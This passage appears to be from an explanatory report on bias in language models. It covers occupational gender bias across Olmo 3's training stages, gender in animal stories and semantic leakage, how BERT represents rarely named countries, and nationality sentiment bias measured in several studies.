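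### Olmo 3 at four stages of training

A better way to isolate the effect of post-training is to test the same model before and after each stage. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, by Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, does this for the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3. Its developers published the base model and a copy after each of three post-training stages. The first stage, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model on example answers. The second, *direct preference optimisation*, trains it on pairs of answers, making the preferred one more likely and the other less likely. The third, *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, trains it on tasks where a program can check the answer.

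At each stage, the model wrote stories about people in 15 occupations, with and without a university education, at four temperatures. The prompt stated the person's gender for half of the 19,200 stories and left it out for the rest. Another language model, Flan-T5, then labelled the gender of each main character.

The table shows how much each stage raised the odds of a female character compared with the base model. The last two columns apply that increase to two hypothetical jobs, one where women are 20% of the base model's characters and one where they are 50%.

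| After | Odds of a woman multiplied by | 95% interval | From 20% | From 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers | 2.31 | 1.72 to 3.11 | 37% | 70% |
| Preferences | 2.77 | 1.65 to 4.65 | 41% | 73% |
| Checkable tasks | 3.14 | 2.14 to 4.62 | 44% | 76% |

Most of the increase came from the example answers. The later stages seem to have added a little more, but their intervals overlap so much that the size of each step is uncertain.

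The differences between occupations were far larger. The odds of a female character were 8.21 times as high for a secretary as for an artist, and 7.40 times as high for a nurse. They were 0.23 times as high for an engineer, 0.016 for a mechanic and 0.006 for a carpenter. The odds for secretaries were over a thousand times those for carpenters, so a threefold increase does little to close the gap. If 1% of the base model's carpenters were women, about 3% of the final model's would be.

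The analysis can't show whether post-training widened or narrowed the gap. It fits one multiplier per stage, shared by all occupations, and one per occupation, shared by all stages, so it would give the same kind of result whether the odds had doubled for every occupation or had quadrupled for some and stayed the same for others.

A university degree doubled the odds of a female character. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.2 to 1 multiplied those odds by roughly 0.4, according to the fitted model. This drop would be expected if women were already the more likely choice for most of these jobs, because low temperatures favour more likely choices.

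When the prompt stated the character's gender, the base model's stories about women were slightly more varied in content than those about men and portrayed their characters slightly more favourably. Post-training made the stories about men much more varied, but the increase for women was small or not significant. Afterwards, stories about men were more varied than those about women by about half a standard deviation. A test that only counts female characters would not detect this change.

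How favourably a story portrayed its character depended much more on the job than on gender. Teachers were portrayed most favourably and mechanics least, 2.15 standard deviations apart, while the gender gap in the base model was 0.20. A university degree made the portrayal 0.54 standard deviations more favourable.

### Why the fine-tuning data don't explain the shift

Gadhia and colleagues counted 2,412,130 female words, such as "she" and "grandmother", and 2,239,724 male ones in the data from this stage, about 2.1 million pairs of requests and answers. If models simply copied frequencies, the example answers would have to contain far more women than men to raise the odds of a woman so much.

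That is a female surplus of only 7.7%. A model that matched this ratio would make about 52% of its characters women, whereas doubling the odds would raise the share of women in a job from 50% to 67%. In most of the 15 occupations, the workers mentioned in the data are mostly men, so counting by occupation predicts a shift in the wrong direction.

This is strong evidence against an explanation based on overall counts, but two gaps remain. Gadhia and colleagues labelled the gender of workers in the users' requests, not in the answers. Fine-tuning usually trains a model to predict only the answers, so they may not have checked the most relevant text by occupation. The counts also mix all kinds of text. If only a few thousand of the answers are stories about invented workers, and most of those feature women, they could teach the model to write such stories about women without changing the totals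 much.

A model could learn to favour female characters from other assistants, because developers often use existing models to write example answers, and those models may already do so. To test this, researchers would need to count the male and female characters in comparable stories in the fine-tuning data, then remove or edit those stories and repeat the fine-tuning. The later training stages need a separate explanation, because Gadhia and colleagues didn't count gender words in the preference pairs or the checkable tasks.

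### Why two base models disagree

Even before post-training, Olmo 3 overrepresented women relative to the American workforce in nearly all of the 84 occupations in a preliminary test. The base version of the older OLMo 7B, however, underrepresented them relative to its training text.

The two studies used different baselines, but that doesn't explain their conflicting results. Women were only about a third of the education workers in the older model's output, even though they hold most such jobs in the United States. Three other differences between the studies could explain the conflict.

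The two models had different prompts. The older model continued fragments such as "I hired a plumber who is". The prompt for Olmo 3 introduces a story about someone's background, aspirations and challenges, with details such as "name, gender, ethnicity" to be filled in. A base model predicts what usually follows such text, so it may well write about a woman more often after an exercise that mentions gender and ethnicity than after a remark about hiring a plumber.

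Olmo 3 was trained on a newer corpus. If that corpus contains many chatbot-written stories with more female than male characters, the base model could have learned this pattern in pretraining. This is a guess, because nobody seems to have counted the male and female characters in such stories.

The older study identified gender by searching for gender words and discarded texts with both male and female ones, while Gadhia and colleagues used Flan-T5 to label gender. On the stories where the prompt had stated the gender, Flan-T5 gave the right label 90.5% of the time, the opposite gender 5.5% and no gender 4%. Even if all the reversals were men labelled as women, they would affect only 11% of the men. That could raise a true share of 30% women to about 38%, still short of a majority. The error rate may be higher for the base model, though, if its stories are less orderly.

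The prompt seems the most likely of these explanations, because other studies have found that changing the task can reverse a model's lean. Neither study tested this directly by giving both prompts to both base models. As in the OLMo 7B study, the base model received a different prompt from the post-trained versions, so the wording could explain some of the jump at the first stage, but not the later increases.

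### How the task can reverse the result

In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) compared ten tests of occupational gender bias on the same ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Two well-known tests with direct questions about stereotypes found almost no bias, because the models usually answered "unknown" or "equal". On tests that forced a choice, the models mostly leaned toward women. In free writing and in sentences with ambiguous pronouns, the models still followed the usual stereotypes.

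This doesn't contradict the storytelling studies, because the free-writing tests measured things like word choice and tone, not the number of female characters. Mickel and colleagues found that models can write mostly about women and still describe them in stereotyped words.

The ten tests also ranked the models differently by bias. Agreement between the rankings was 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, no better than chance. Each test had only 12 to 40 questions, so some of the disagreement is noise. But the rankings still didn't agree for six older or smaller models, which differed more from each other. Guey and colleagues conclude that the tests probably measure different things.

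Forcing a model to choose a gender can also favour men. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) tested models that process images, using pictures of workers whose gender was unclear. When asked what the person was doing, most of the models wrote neutral sentences like "the person is arranging flowers". They mostly answered "male" when asked to guess the person's gender, a default that the neutral descriptions had hidden. For florists, a model wrote in its reasoning that people associate the job with women, but still answered "male".

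Newer models also differ from each other. For *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, Bolzoni and Capraro (2026) gave ten models childlike sentences about toys, hobbies and other interests, and asked for the name, age and gender of a possible writer. One sentence was about a doll called Molly, and its counterpart was about a Superman figure. The table shows how often the answers went against the stereotype, counting a non-binary writer as half.

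| Model | "Feminine" sentence, male writer | "Masculine" sentence, female writer |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | 15.8% | 39.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9.8% | 9.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 11.5% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3.6 | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31.1% | 1.3% |

Mistral Small 4 leaned toward girls and Gemini 3.1 Pro toward boys, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 had no clear preference. Earlier GPT models had leaned strongly toward girls on the same sentences, so a company's next model may lean differently from its last. All of these models followed the stereotype most of the time. The sentences were about children, not workers, and three of the 20 pairs stated the writer's gender, which slightly lowers all the percentages.

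Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, is the newest model in any of these studies, and several newer models have replaced it and its competitors. Developers' own tests may not fill this gap. The bias chapter in OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 lists one test, "first-person fairness", which OpenAI says measures whether ChatGPT treats users differently depending on their names. It doesn't measure the gender of the people a model writes about.

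### When the character is an animal

Models prefer male characters in stories about animals, which they should not do if post-training had simply taught them to prefer female characters. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) had six models continue a story that begins with a bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit announcing, "I must go to the river" (or to a farm, a kitchen or a store). They collected 23,800 continuations and checked which pronouns referred to the animal.

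| Writer | Female | Male | No gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.8% | 34.3% | 62.0% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 3.2% | 11.5% | 85.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.8% | 40.2% | 57.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.8% | 65.2% | 33.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.7% | 62.7% | 35.6% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.2% | 27.9% | 71.9% |
| All models | 2.2% | 40.6% | 57.2% |
| People | 13.4% | 39.8% | 46.7% |

Stories count as having no gender if they refer to the animal as "it" or repeat a phrase such as "the pig". Only two of the 23,800 stories used "they" for a single animal.

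The people in the last row were 1,327 readers of *The Pudding*, an online magazine, who completed nearly the same story but saw only the version with the river. In that version, 2.8% of the models' animals were female and 31.6% were male. The models were therefore closer to five times less likely than people to make an animal female, rather than the six times that Finkley and colleagues report. They also made fewer animals male than people did. The difference is clearest among animals that had a gender, of which about 25% were female in the readers' stories and 8% in the models'.

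Finkley and colleagues at the University of Washington suspect that developers use neutral wording to avoid gender bias, and that this removes female characters along with the stereotypes. The university calls this a hypothesis because outsiders can't inspect most of the models (University of Washington, 2026). A simpler explanation is that a model could have learned much of its neutral wording from ordinary text, where "it" is a normal pronoun for an animal.

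Word frequency could also explain why the models' stories have so few female animals. In an earlier study of 300 popular children's books, described in the same university release, most common animals were usually male, and frogs and wolves were male more than 90% of the time. But cats, ducks and birds were slightly more often female. In the models' stories, cats were female only 7% of the time, and 96% of birds had no gender. The books predict the general lean toward males better than they predict the results for individual animals.

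One could test these explanations with Olmo 3, because its base model and training text are public, but the study included only the post-trained version. Post-training had raised the share of women among the model's human workers, but this change didn't extend to animals. The model wrote about 3.6 times as many male animals as female ones.

Names might be part of the reason. The prompts for workers in Olmo 3 and in *More Women, Same Stereotypes* asked for a name, which usually settles the character's gender before the first pronoun. The animal story prompt didn't, so the model could write "he" or "it" without first choosing a name. If post-training mainly changed which names a model uses, it would affect human characters more than unnamed animals. None of these studies tested this explanation.

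### Walking past a cosmetics store

A model may also guess a person's job from a detail that has little to do with it. Given "He likes yellow. He works as", some models answer "school bus driver". Researchers call this *semantic leakage*. A word in the prompt that should be irrelevant makes related words more likely in the answer.

The answer could be a reasonable guess about the man's character, since someone who likes yellow might enjoy driving a yellow bus. Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, tested this by giving the preference to someone else. They used prompts such as "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is" and measured how often the answer was closer in meaning to koalas than the answer given without the first sentence, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

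All nine models tested scored above 50%, and four of them leaked more when the two names differed than when they matched. Henry's taste in animals is irrelevant to Michael's diet, so the word "koalas" affected the answer just by being there, not by helping the models build a sensible profile of Michael.

Chen, West and Gonen then did the same with gender, using 124 places, jobs, hobbies and interests that people associate with men or women. In one example, someone "shopped at a cosmetics store" in the direct version and "walked past a cosmetics store" in the indirect version. The researchers asked for the person's likely gender in each prompt, and used a control prompt that replaced the store with something neutral.

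With the indirect prompts, things associated with women raised the share of "female" answers from 14.2% to 34.8%. Across all 124 items, the shift toward the stereotype was 73% as large with the indirect prompts as with the direct ones. If the models were reasoning about the person, shopping at a cosmetics store should shift their answers far more than walking past one.

The same thing happened before the models wrote an answer. For four base models, the researchers compared the probabilities of female words such as "she" and male words such as "he" right after the first sentence. The table shows how much each version raised the odds of the stereotyped gender compared with the control prompt.

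| Base model | Odds multiplied by, direct version | Odds multiplied by, indirect version |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.0 | 1.6 |

Measured in log-odds, the indirect version kept 81% of the direct shift on average. Because these are base models, post-training can't be the cause.

Some of the indirect prompts do give a little real evidence of gender. Advertisers target people by gender, so a person who "saw an online ad" for a cosmetics store is somewhat more likely to be a woman. The same may be true of someone who mentions a friend working as a nurse, since people often have friends of their own gender. Writers also tend to mention a shop for a reason, so a model trained on their text could learn to treat the shop as relevant. But waiting for a bus outside the store is very weak evidence, and none of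 these reasons would explain Henry's koalas. Association is the simpler explanation for both results.

The result also fits the idea that models learn from which words appear together. For all 124 items, the researchers' label of male or female matched the direction of the association in GloVe vectors, which come from co-occurrence counts. The match is only in direction, and some GloVe scores were very close to zero. The study didn't test whether items with a stronger skew in the counts also produced larger shifts.

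Nearby words don't always have this effect. In the animal stories, 1.8% of the animals in kitchens were female, compared with 2.4% on farms, although a kitchen might be expected to suggest a female character and a farm a male one. The leakage study prompted for a person's gender or measured the odds of gendered words directly, while the animal stories didn't require a gender and usually didn't specify one.

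## How models represent countries that are rarely named

Some countries' names are rare in the text used to train language models. Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) estimate in *Richer Countries and Richer Representations* that "India" appears about 505,000 times in the training text of BERT, an older model that fills in blanks, and "Uzbekistan" about 13,000 times. A model may represent a rarely named country poorly even if none of the text about it mentions war or poverty.

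### From a rare name to a less distinct vector

Frequency could affect a country's vector in several steps:

1. The tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, has a fixed list of about 30,000 tokens in BERT. Common words are more likely to be on the list. "France" and "Haiti" each have a token, while the rarer "Andorra" becomes "And" and "orra".
2. During pretraining, the model sees a common name like "France" in more sentences than a rarer one like "Haiti", and probably in a wider range of them.
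3. The vectors that BERT computes for a common name vary more from sentence to sentence.
4. The vectors for rarer names tend to be closer to those of other countries. "France" had a cosine of at least 0.7 with 21 other countries, and "Haiti" with 59.

BERT has a single token for "Haiti", so it doesn't split the name into pieces, but its vectors for the name are still close to those of many other countries.

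### Which names the tokenizer splits

BERT has a single token for the names of 134 of the 193 United Nations members. Another 34 have names of several words, and the other 25 have one-word names that the tokenizer splits. Names with one token appear about 75,000 times on average, names with three tokens 8,700 times, and names with four or more tokens 4,300 times. Frequency explains 38% of the variation in the number of tokens. It would probably explain more without names like "United States", which has two tokens despite being very common.

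The differences are larger for cities. Among cities with a one-word name and more than 100,000 people, BERT has a token for 53 of the 64 in the United Kingdom, but for only one of the 89 in Nigeria (Lagos).

Newer tokenizers also treat names unequally. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026) examined American first names in 12 tokenizers. The tokenizers had single tokens for 47.2% of the names associated with white people and 17.6% of those associated with Black people, and all 12 favoured men's names.

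It is less clear whether splitting a name into pieces causes errors. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) found that a language model located towns more accurately when the tokenizer split their names less. But common names are usually split into fewer pieces, and there is also more text about the places they refer to, so the amount of text could explain both the fewer pieces and the better accuracy. In an example from *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025), one model split "Helsinki" into three pieces and another into four, and both correctly placed it in Finland.

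### Measuring how much a word's vectors vary

Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, measured how much a word's vectors vary. They computed BERT's vectors for a word in ten different sentences and found the radius of the *bounding sphere*, the smallest sphere that contains all ten vectors. Across 500 words, the radius had a correlation of 0.63 with the logarithm of the word's frequency. Because the vectors have 768 dimensions, a 1% longer radius gives the sphere about 2,000 times the volume.

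They then repeated this for countries. The table shows each region's average radius as a percentage of North America's. For the middle column, they put every country's name into the same sentences, such as one about visiting the country to try its food.

| Region | BERT, Wikipedia sentences | BERT, identical sentences | Multilingual BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Europe | 92% | 89% | 89% |
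| Middle East | 92% | 92% | 88% |
| Asia | 91% | 89% | 88% |
| South America | 89% | 88% | 91% |
| Oceania | 87% | 88% | 81% |
| Central America and Caribbean | 85% | 87% | 83% |
| Africa | 85% | 87% | 83% |

The radius also had a correlation of 0.36 with the logarithm of a country's gross domestic product (GDP).

Because the test sentences were identical, they can't be the only source of the differences. Zhou and colleagues suggest that BERT puts more information about the surrounding sentence into the vectors of common words. In a separate experiment, a simple classifier used a word's vector to identify which of 30 sentences the word came from. Its error rate was 4.5% for words that occurred fewer than 1,000 times in the training text and less than 0.07% for words that occurred more than 100,000 times.

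However, using identical sentences also reduces the gap between Europe and Africa from seven percentage points to two. Most of the remaining difference is between North America and everywhere else, and North America here probably means only the United States, Canada and Mexico. The evidence that frequency affects how varied a word's vectors are is therefore stronger than the evidence for a general divide between continents.

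### How distinct the countries are

The 2022 paper measured how similar the countries' vectors are, using only the 134 names that are a single token. The vectors for the rarest tenth of these names had an average cosine similarity of 0.610 with each other, compared with 0.582 for the most common tenth. Frequency explained 8% of the variation in a country's average similarity to all the others, or 9% when the sentences were identical. The effect is real but small, and the contrast between France and Haiti is much larger than these averages suggest.

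When a tokenizer splits country names into pieces, how similar the names appear to each other depends on how researchers combine the pieces. Zhou and colleagues found that split names were more similar to each other than whole names were (0.668 against 0.628) when they averaged the vectors of the pieces, but less similar (0.589 against 0.625) when they used only the first piece. These results therefore don't show that splitting makes countries less distinct.

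A model may still distinguish two countries whose vectors have a high cosine. In the 2021 paper, a classifier had to identify a word from one of its vectors, choosing from 1,000 words. It was wrong 3% of the time for words that appear between 100 and 1,000 times in the training text, and 40% for words that appear more than ten million times. Rare words were easier to identify, probably because their vectors vary less.

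Cosine similarity may also exaggerate how alike rare names are. Compared with people's ratings of word pairs, it tended to be too high for words with small spheres and too low for words with large ones. WEAT has a similar problem, in that word frequency affects the measure itself.

### Filling in the name of a country

In a more practical test, Zhou and colleagues took 100 Wikipedia sentences for each of the 134 countries, hid the country's name and had BERT fill in the blank. BERT was right 42% of the time for the richest quarter of countries and 26% for the poorest quarter. (The paper's text describes these groups by frequency, but its results table uses GDP.) The ten countries BERT named most often made up 25% of its guesses and the ten it named least often made up 2%, although each group was the right answer in about 7% of the sentences.

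BERT fills each blank with a single token, so it can't predict "Andorra", which is split into several. This is the clearest drawback of splitting a name, but it doesn't apply to models that write text one token after another.

Some of the errors were severe. For "The poorest country in the world is", BERT predicted China, India and Brazil. It also failed to predict Ghana as the country that produces the most cocoa, although "Ghana" has its own token. That example is flawed because Ivory Coast produces more cocoa than Ghana. However, BERT couldn't have predicted Ivory Coast, since the name is more than one token.

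### Frequency and national wealth

The number of times a country's name appears in BERT's training text has a correlation of 0.82 with the country's GDP. Poorer countries are therefore more likely to have less distinct vectors, lower accuracy and names that are split into several tokens, even if the model learns nothing about wealth itself.

Factors other than wealth also affect how often people write about a country. Syria and Senegal had similar GDPs in 2019, at about $20 billion and $24 billion, but "Syria" appears 54,000 times and "Senegal" 15,000 times. Syria's civil war is probably part of the reason. If so, a war both makes a country's name more common and skews the contexts it appears in, so the effects of frequency and context are hard to separate in real text.

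### Attempts to close the gap

Zhou and colleagues first tested whether more training text would help, using a multilingual version of BERT and RoBERTa, which learned from much more text. They also trained BERT further on 1,000 Wikipedia sentences for each of 20 randomly chosen countries.

| Model | Accuracy, poorest quarter | Accuracy, richest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 26% | 42% |
| Multilingual BERT | 15% | 29% |
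| RoBERTa | 14% | 39% |
| BERT with further training | 28% | 38% |

More text didn't close the gap, and RoBERTa's was the largest. The extra text probably had much the same imbalance between countries.

The further training raised accuracy on the 20 chosen countries from 32% to 45%, but lowered it on the others from 32% to 29%. Average accuracy across all 134 countries hardly changed. The 20 countries were the right answer in 15% of the sentences, yet their share of the model's guesses rose from 18% to 44%. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from the model naming these countries more often rather than learning more about them.

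The paper also proposes giving every country its own token, publishing the word frequencies of training texts, and guaranteeing a minimum quality of representation for important names. It didn't test any of these proposals.

### What has changed in newer models

Today's assistants are far larger than BERT and can name far more countries correctly. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5 on all 54 African countries. The model correctly answered 98% of the questions about politics and 96% of those about culture, but only 26% of those about official statistics, such as fertility rates. Frontier models seem to know the prominent facts even about countries that English text rarely mentions.

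The gap between countries remains on detailed questions. Afolabi and colleagues asked eight models the same 100 questions about population and health for each of Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. In English, the models averaged 20% for Nigeria, 49% for the United Kingdom and 50% for the United States. The three strongest models, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6, scored between 66% and 79% on the British and American questions but no more than 29% on the Nigerian ones.

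Models show a similar pattern on news events. *TiEBe* (Almeida, Bonás and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models, the newest of them GPT-4.1, on events in 22 countries. On events before 2023, which happened before any model's training ended, accuracy for nine countries was at least 20 percentage points lower than for the United States, and the largest gap was 40 points. Average accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.73 with GDP but only 0.15 with population. Wealth may be a proxy for the amount of text here, but neither study counted how often the countries' names appear in the training text.

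Studies of other subjects measure frequency more directly. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that, in every language it examined, models were more likely to recall facts that appeared more often in the training text. In Russian, recall was nearly perfect for facts that appeared more than 1,000 times. That count is close to the lowest threshold that Merullo and colleagues found for co-occurrences.

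Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for academic references on 24 topics, and used the number of publications on each topic as a rough measure of its frequency. Their formula for the quality of the answers is

log-odds of quality = 1.48 × log₁₀(model size) + 0.46 × log₁₀(publications) − 5.19

with model size in billions of parameters. According to this formula, a model ten times as large should do equally well on a topic with about 1,600 times fewer publications. Scale therefore helps a great deal, but the rarest topics can still be out of reach. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change, which has 1.2 million publications, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. Across all 24 topics, however, frequency had almost no correlation with this model's scores (0.02), so the effect may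 be limited to very rare topics in the largest models.

A model may also fail to recall a fact it has stored. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, took facts from Wikipedia and gave models the original passage up to the point where the answer appears. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply the answer, then asked about it in ordinary questions. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least viewed fifth of pages and 99.5% of those from the most viewed fifth. Without step-by-step reasoning, it recalled 63% of the stored facts from the least viewed pages and 85% of those from the most viewed. Reasoning reduced this gap from 21 points to 12.5. For the best models, rare facts now seem to be at a disadvantage mainly in recall.

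Some results don't fit a simple explanation based on how often text names a country:

- The United States has a much larger presence online than the United Kingdom, but the models' average scores in *NaijaFacts* differed by at most one point. Perhaps both countries appear so often that more text makes little difference.
- In the African test, Claude Opus 5 scored 53% for Guinea, 47% for South Africa and 36% for Nigeria, though people write far more in English about South Africa and Nigeria. Afolabi and colleagues suggest that many statistics are hard to learn because they appear in tables inside PDF reports. In that case, what matters is how often text states the particular fact.
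- Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Chronicles of RiDiC*, found that GPT-5 was less accurate about rivers, natural disasters and cars with rarely viewed Wikipedia pages, but found no clear bias by continent. For example, 55% of its claims about African rivers were correct, compared with 45% for European ones.

### Falling back on the region

A model trained on little text about a country may describe it in terms of the surrounding region. If the country's vector is close to those of its neighbours, text about the neighbours could affect what the model writes about the country. None of the studies above tested this hypothesis.

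Suppose that "war" appears in 20% of the sentences about a region's countries, but never in those about two peaceful ones, one named in 2,000 sentences and the other in 20. Suppose also that a model estimates how often "war" appears with each country by adding 100 imaginary sentences that match the regional average to the country's own. The estimate would be about 1% for the first country and 17% for the second. The rarely named country would get a strong association with war even though the word never appears with it. Real models don't use this formula, but they may do something similar when they generalise.

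There are some hints that models fall back on more general patterns for countries that are rarely named. *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (2024) looked for foods and clothing that a model had memorised as belonging to each of 110 cultures. The number of memorised foods correlated at 0.67 with the number of training documents that mention the culture. For about 60% of the cultures, the model had memorised no clothing, so any clothing it describes for them probably comes from more general patterns.

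*Broken Words, Broken Performance* also includes a question about the Raysko Praskalo waterfall in Bulgaria. Four models placed it in Slovenia, Russia, Serbia, and Bosnia and Herzegovina. Most people in these countries speak a Slavic language, as in Bulgaria, so the errors don't look random. But this is a single question, and the models may have guessed from the sound of the name.

Researchers could use the wrong answers in *NaijaFacts* to test whether models fall back on the region when a country is rarely named. If they do, their wrong figures for these countries should be closer to the regional average than their wrong figures for often-named ones. Countries that differ sharply from their neighbours would be the most informative, because for other countries the regional average is a reasonable guess.

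## How models describe countries and their people

Suppose country A appears 1,000 times in a corpus, including 400 times in war reports, and country B appears 100,000 times, including 5,000 times in war reports. War reports make up 40% of A's mentions and 5% of B's, so A's link with war is eight times as strong.

The country a model connects with war may then depend on the question. A model that copies these frequencies will write about war eight times as often after A's name as after B's. But if someone asks it to name a country at war, it will answer B 12.5 times as often as A, because B has 5,000 war mentions and A has 400.

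To weaken A's link with war to the level of B's, the corpus would need another 7,000 mentions of A outside war reports.

### Why war can dominate a country's coverage

If foreign newspapers print ten articles a year about a small country at peace and 300 in a year of war, then nine peaceful years and one year of war produce 390 articles, 300 of them (77%) from the war year. Gordon and Van Durme found the same reporting bias for plane crashes. It especially affects rarely named countries, because they get little other coverage.

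There is some evidence that the tone of news differs between countries. In *Nationality Bias in Text Generation*, Venkit, Gautam and colleagues (2023) collected 50 English-language articles about or from each country, using online newspapers and magazines, and scored their tone from −1 to 1. The articles averaged 0.61 for Finland and 0.50 for France, but 0.08 for Libya and Sudan. Tone is a poor measure of how much of the coverage is about war, though. The articles for the United Kingdom averaged 0.10, and the study didn't count how many articles were about conflict.

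A model might link a country with war because coverage of the country is skewed, because the country really is at war, or because the training text about it mainly reflects one nation's viewpoint, such as a rival's. These causes can overlap, since a rival's newspapers may exaggerate a real war.

### Early tests of nationality and violence

Older models already connected some nationalities with violence. *UNQOVERing Stereotyping Biases via Underspecified Questions* (Li, Khot and colleagues, 2020) tested question-answering models on short passages. In one, a Libyan man and a French man live in the same city, and the question is which man was dangerous. The passage doesn't answer the question, so an unbiased model should favour neither. The study combined 69 nationalities with 64 negative attributes to make about 1.2 million examples.

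The raw answers were misleading, because the models were sensitive to the order of the two people and often ignored the meaning of the question. Li and colleagues therefore asked each question in both orders, and also asked the opposite question, such as who could never be dangerous. For each nationality, they calculated

preference = average score on the question − average score on its opposite

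and compared the two preferences. The correction could reverse a result. In an example with first names, a model seemed to favour Jennifer over Gerald as the hunter, but the corrected score favoured Gerald.

The strongest associations included Syria and Yemen with killing, and Somalia with a bad reputation. One version of RoBERTa linked killing to Syria rather than the other nationality in about 99% of the comparisons. Across five models, a clear boundary separated Western countries from the rest. However, Li and colleagues didn't compare these associations with word counts, so the results could come from any of the three causes.

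Models trained on questions about news articles were less biased than those trained on questions about Wikipedia. News text therefore doesn't always make a model more biased, though at this stage of training the models were learning to find answers in a passage rather than to predict text.

Venkit and colleagues had GPT-2 write 100 stories for each of 193 nationalities, using openings such as "The French people are", and compared the tone of the stories with that of the news articles.

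| Country | News articles | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| France | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| United Kingdom | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Libya | 0.08 | −0.70 |
| Sierra Leone | 0.23 | −0.70 |
| South Sudan | 0.17 | −0.73 |

GPT-2's stories were usually more negative than the articles, with the United Kingdom as an exception. On average, the stories scored 0.11 lower than the articles for the five countries GPT-2 treated best and 0.83 lower for the five it treated worst. The gap between the two groups was 0.31 in the articles and 1.04 in the stories, so GPT-2 seems to have greatly exaggerated an existing difference.

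But the articles aren't GPT-2's training text, so this doesn't show that the model is more skewed than its own corpus. GPT-2 learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while the news articles include some from local papers, which also cover topics such as sport and business. If Reddit users mostly link to pages about South Sudan when something terrible happens there, GPT-2 may have reproduced its corpus quite faithfully. The opening also invites sweeping statements about a people, which news articles seldom make.

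The study reports that the tone of the stories correlated at 0.94 with countries' economic status and at 0.82 with their number of internet users. The averages of just four income groups and five internet groups give the same figures, so the correlations show little about individual countries, which can differ widely within a group.

### Six models in six languages

The closest test of the frequency explanation for countries comes from Köksal, Yalcin and colleagues (2023), in *Language-Agnostic Bias Detection in Language Models with Bias Probing*. They studied six models similar to BERT, each trained on a single language: Arabic, Dutch, English, French, German or Turkish. Their method has three steps:

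1. Write more than 3,500 positive and negative sentences in each language, such as "This day is making me feel happy", without mentioning any nationality.
2. Run the model on these sentences, and train a simple classifier to tell positive from negative using the model's vectors. The model itself doesn't change.
3. Give the classifier a neutral sentence, such as "This Syrian person is neutral", and the same sentence with a blank in place of "Syrian". The difference between the two scores is the nationality's *relative sentiment*.

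The classifier never saw a nationality during training, so any difference should come from how the model represents the word.

The same nationality could score very differently in different languages. In one example, the Turkish model gave +0.16 for a Turkish person and −0.17 for a Greek one, while the Dutch model gave −0.40 for the Turkish person and +0.40 for the Greek one. Conditions in Greece can't explain this reversal, because they are the same whichever language a model has learned.

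Syrians, Israelis and Afghans scored low in most of the models, which Köksal and colleagues link to negative news about conflict. Other low scores seem to reflect a particular nation's history. Armenians, for example, scored lowest in the Turkish model, and Germans scored negatively in the Dutch, English and French ones. Some minorities scored well, such as Turks in the German model and Senegalese people in the French one, perhaps because large minorities write some of the text the models learn from.

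These explanations are plausible, but Köksal and colleagues found them after seeing the scores, and one could probably find some history to explain almost any ranking. For example, they attribute the low score of Armenians in Turkish to a conflict going back to the First World War, and the high score of Koreans to Turkey's military support in the Korean War.

The comparison with training text is more informative. For English BERT, Köksal and colleagues found all the sentences in Wikipedia and a collection of books that mention any of 30 nationalities or larger groups. They hid the group's name and had another model rate how positive each sentence was, from 0 to 1. Some of the results:

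| Group | Sentences | Tone of the training text | Relative sentiment in BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syrian | 43,000 | 0.55 | −0.20 |
| Vietnamese | 39,000 | 0.57 | +0.03 |
| Turk | 7,000 | 0.57 | −0.48 |
| Israeli | 88,000 | 0.58 | +0.04 |
| Afghan | 24,000 | 0.60 | +0.06 |
| German | 593,000 | 0.63 | −0.21 |
| Nigerian | 25,000 | 0.68 | +0.24 |
| Brazilian | 76,000 | 0.72 | +0.40 |
| American | 1,554,000 | 0.72 | +0.08 |

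Across all 30 groups, the tone of the text had a correlation of 0.59 with BERT's relative sentiment, accounting for about a third of the variation. Excluding "Turk", the most extreme case, lowers the correlation to about 0.54. The logarithm of the number of sentences has a correlation of only about 0.06 with relative sentiment. The tone of what people write about a group therefore seems to matter much more here than how often they write about it.

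The evidence about conflict is weaker. Vietnamese, Israelis and Afghans are among the five groups with the most negative text, yet English BERT was close to neutral about all three. The study also measured tone, not how often a name appears with words like "war". The correlation does not prove that the sentences caused the scores, although Köksal and colleagues argue that it strongly suggests they did.

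The scores seem fairly reliable. They hardly changed with a different type of classifier (the average correlation was 0.94). Using sentences from web pages instead of the researchers' own also made little difference, except in Arabic.

### Friendlier text from assistants
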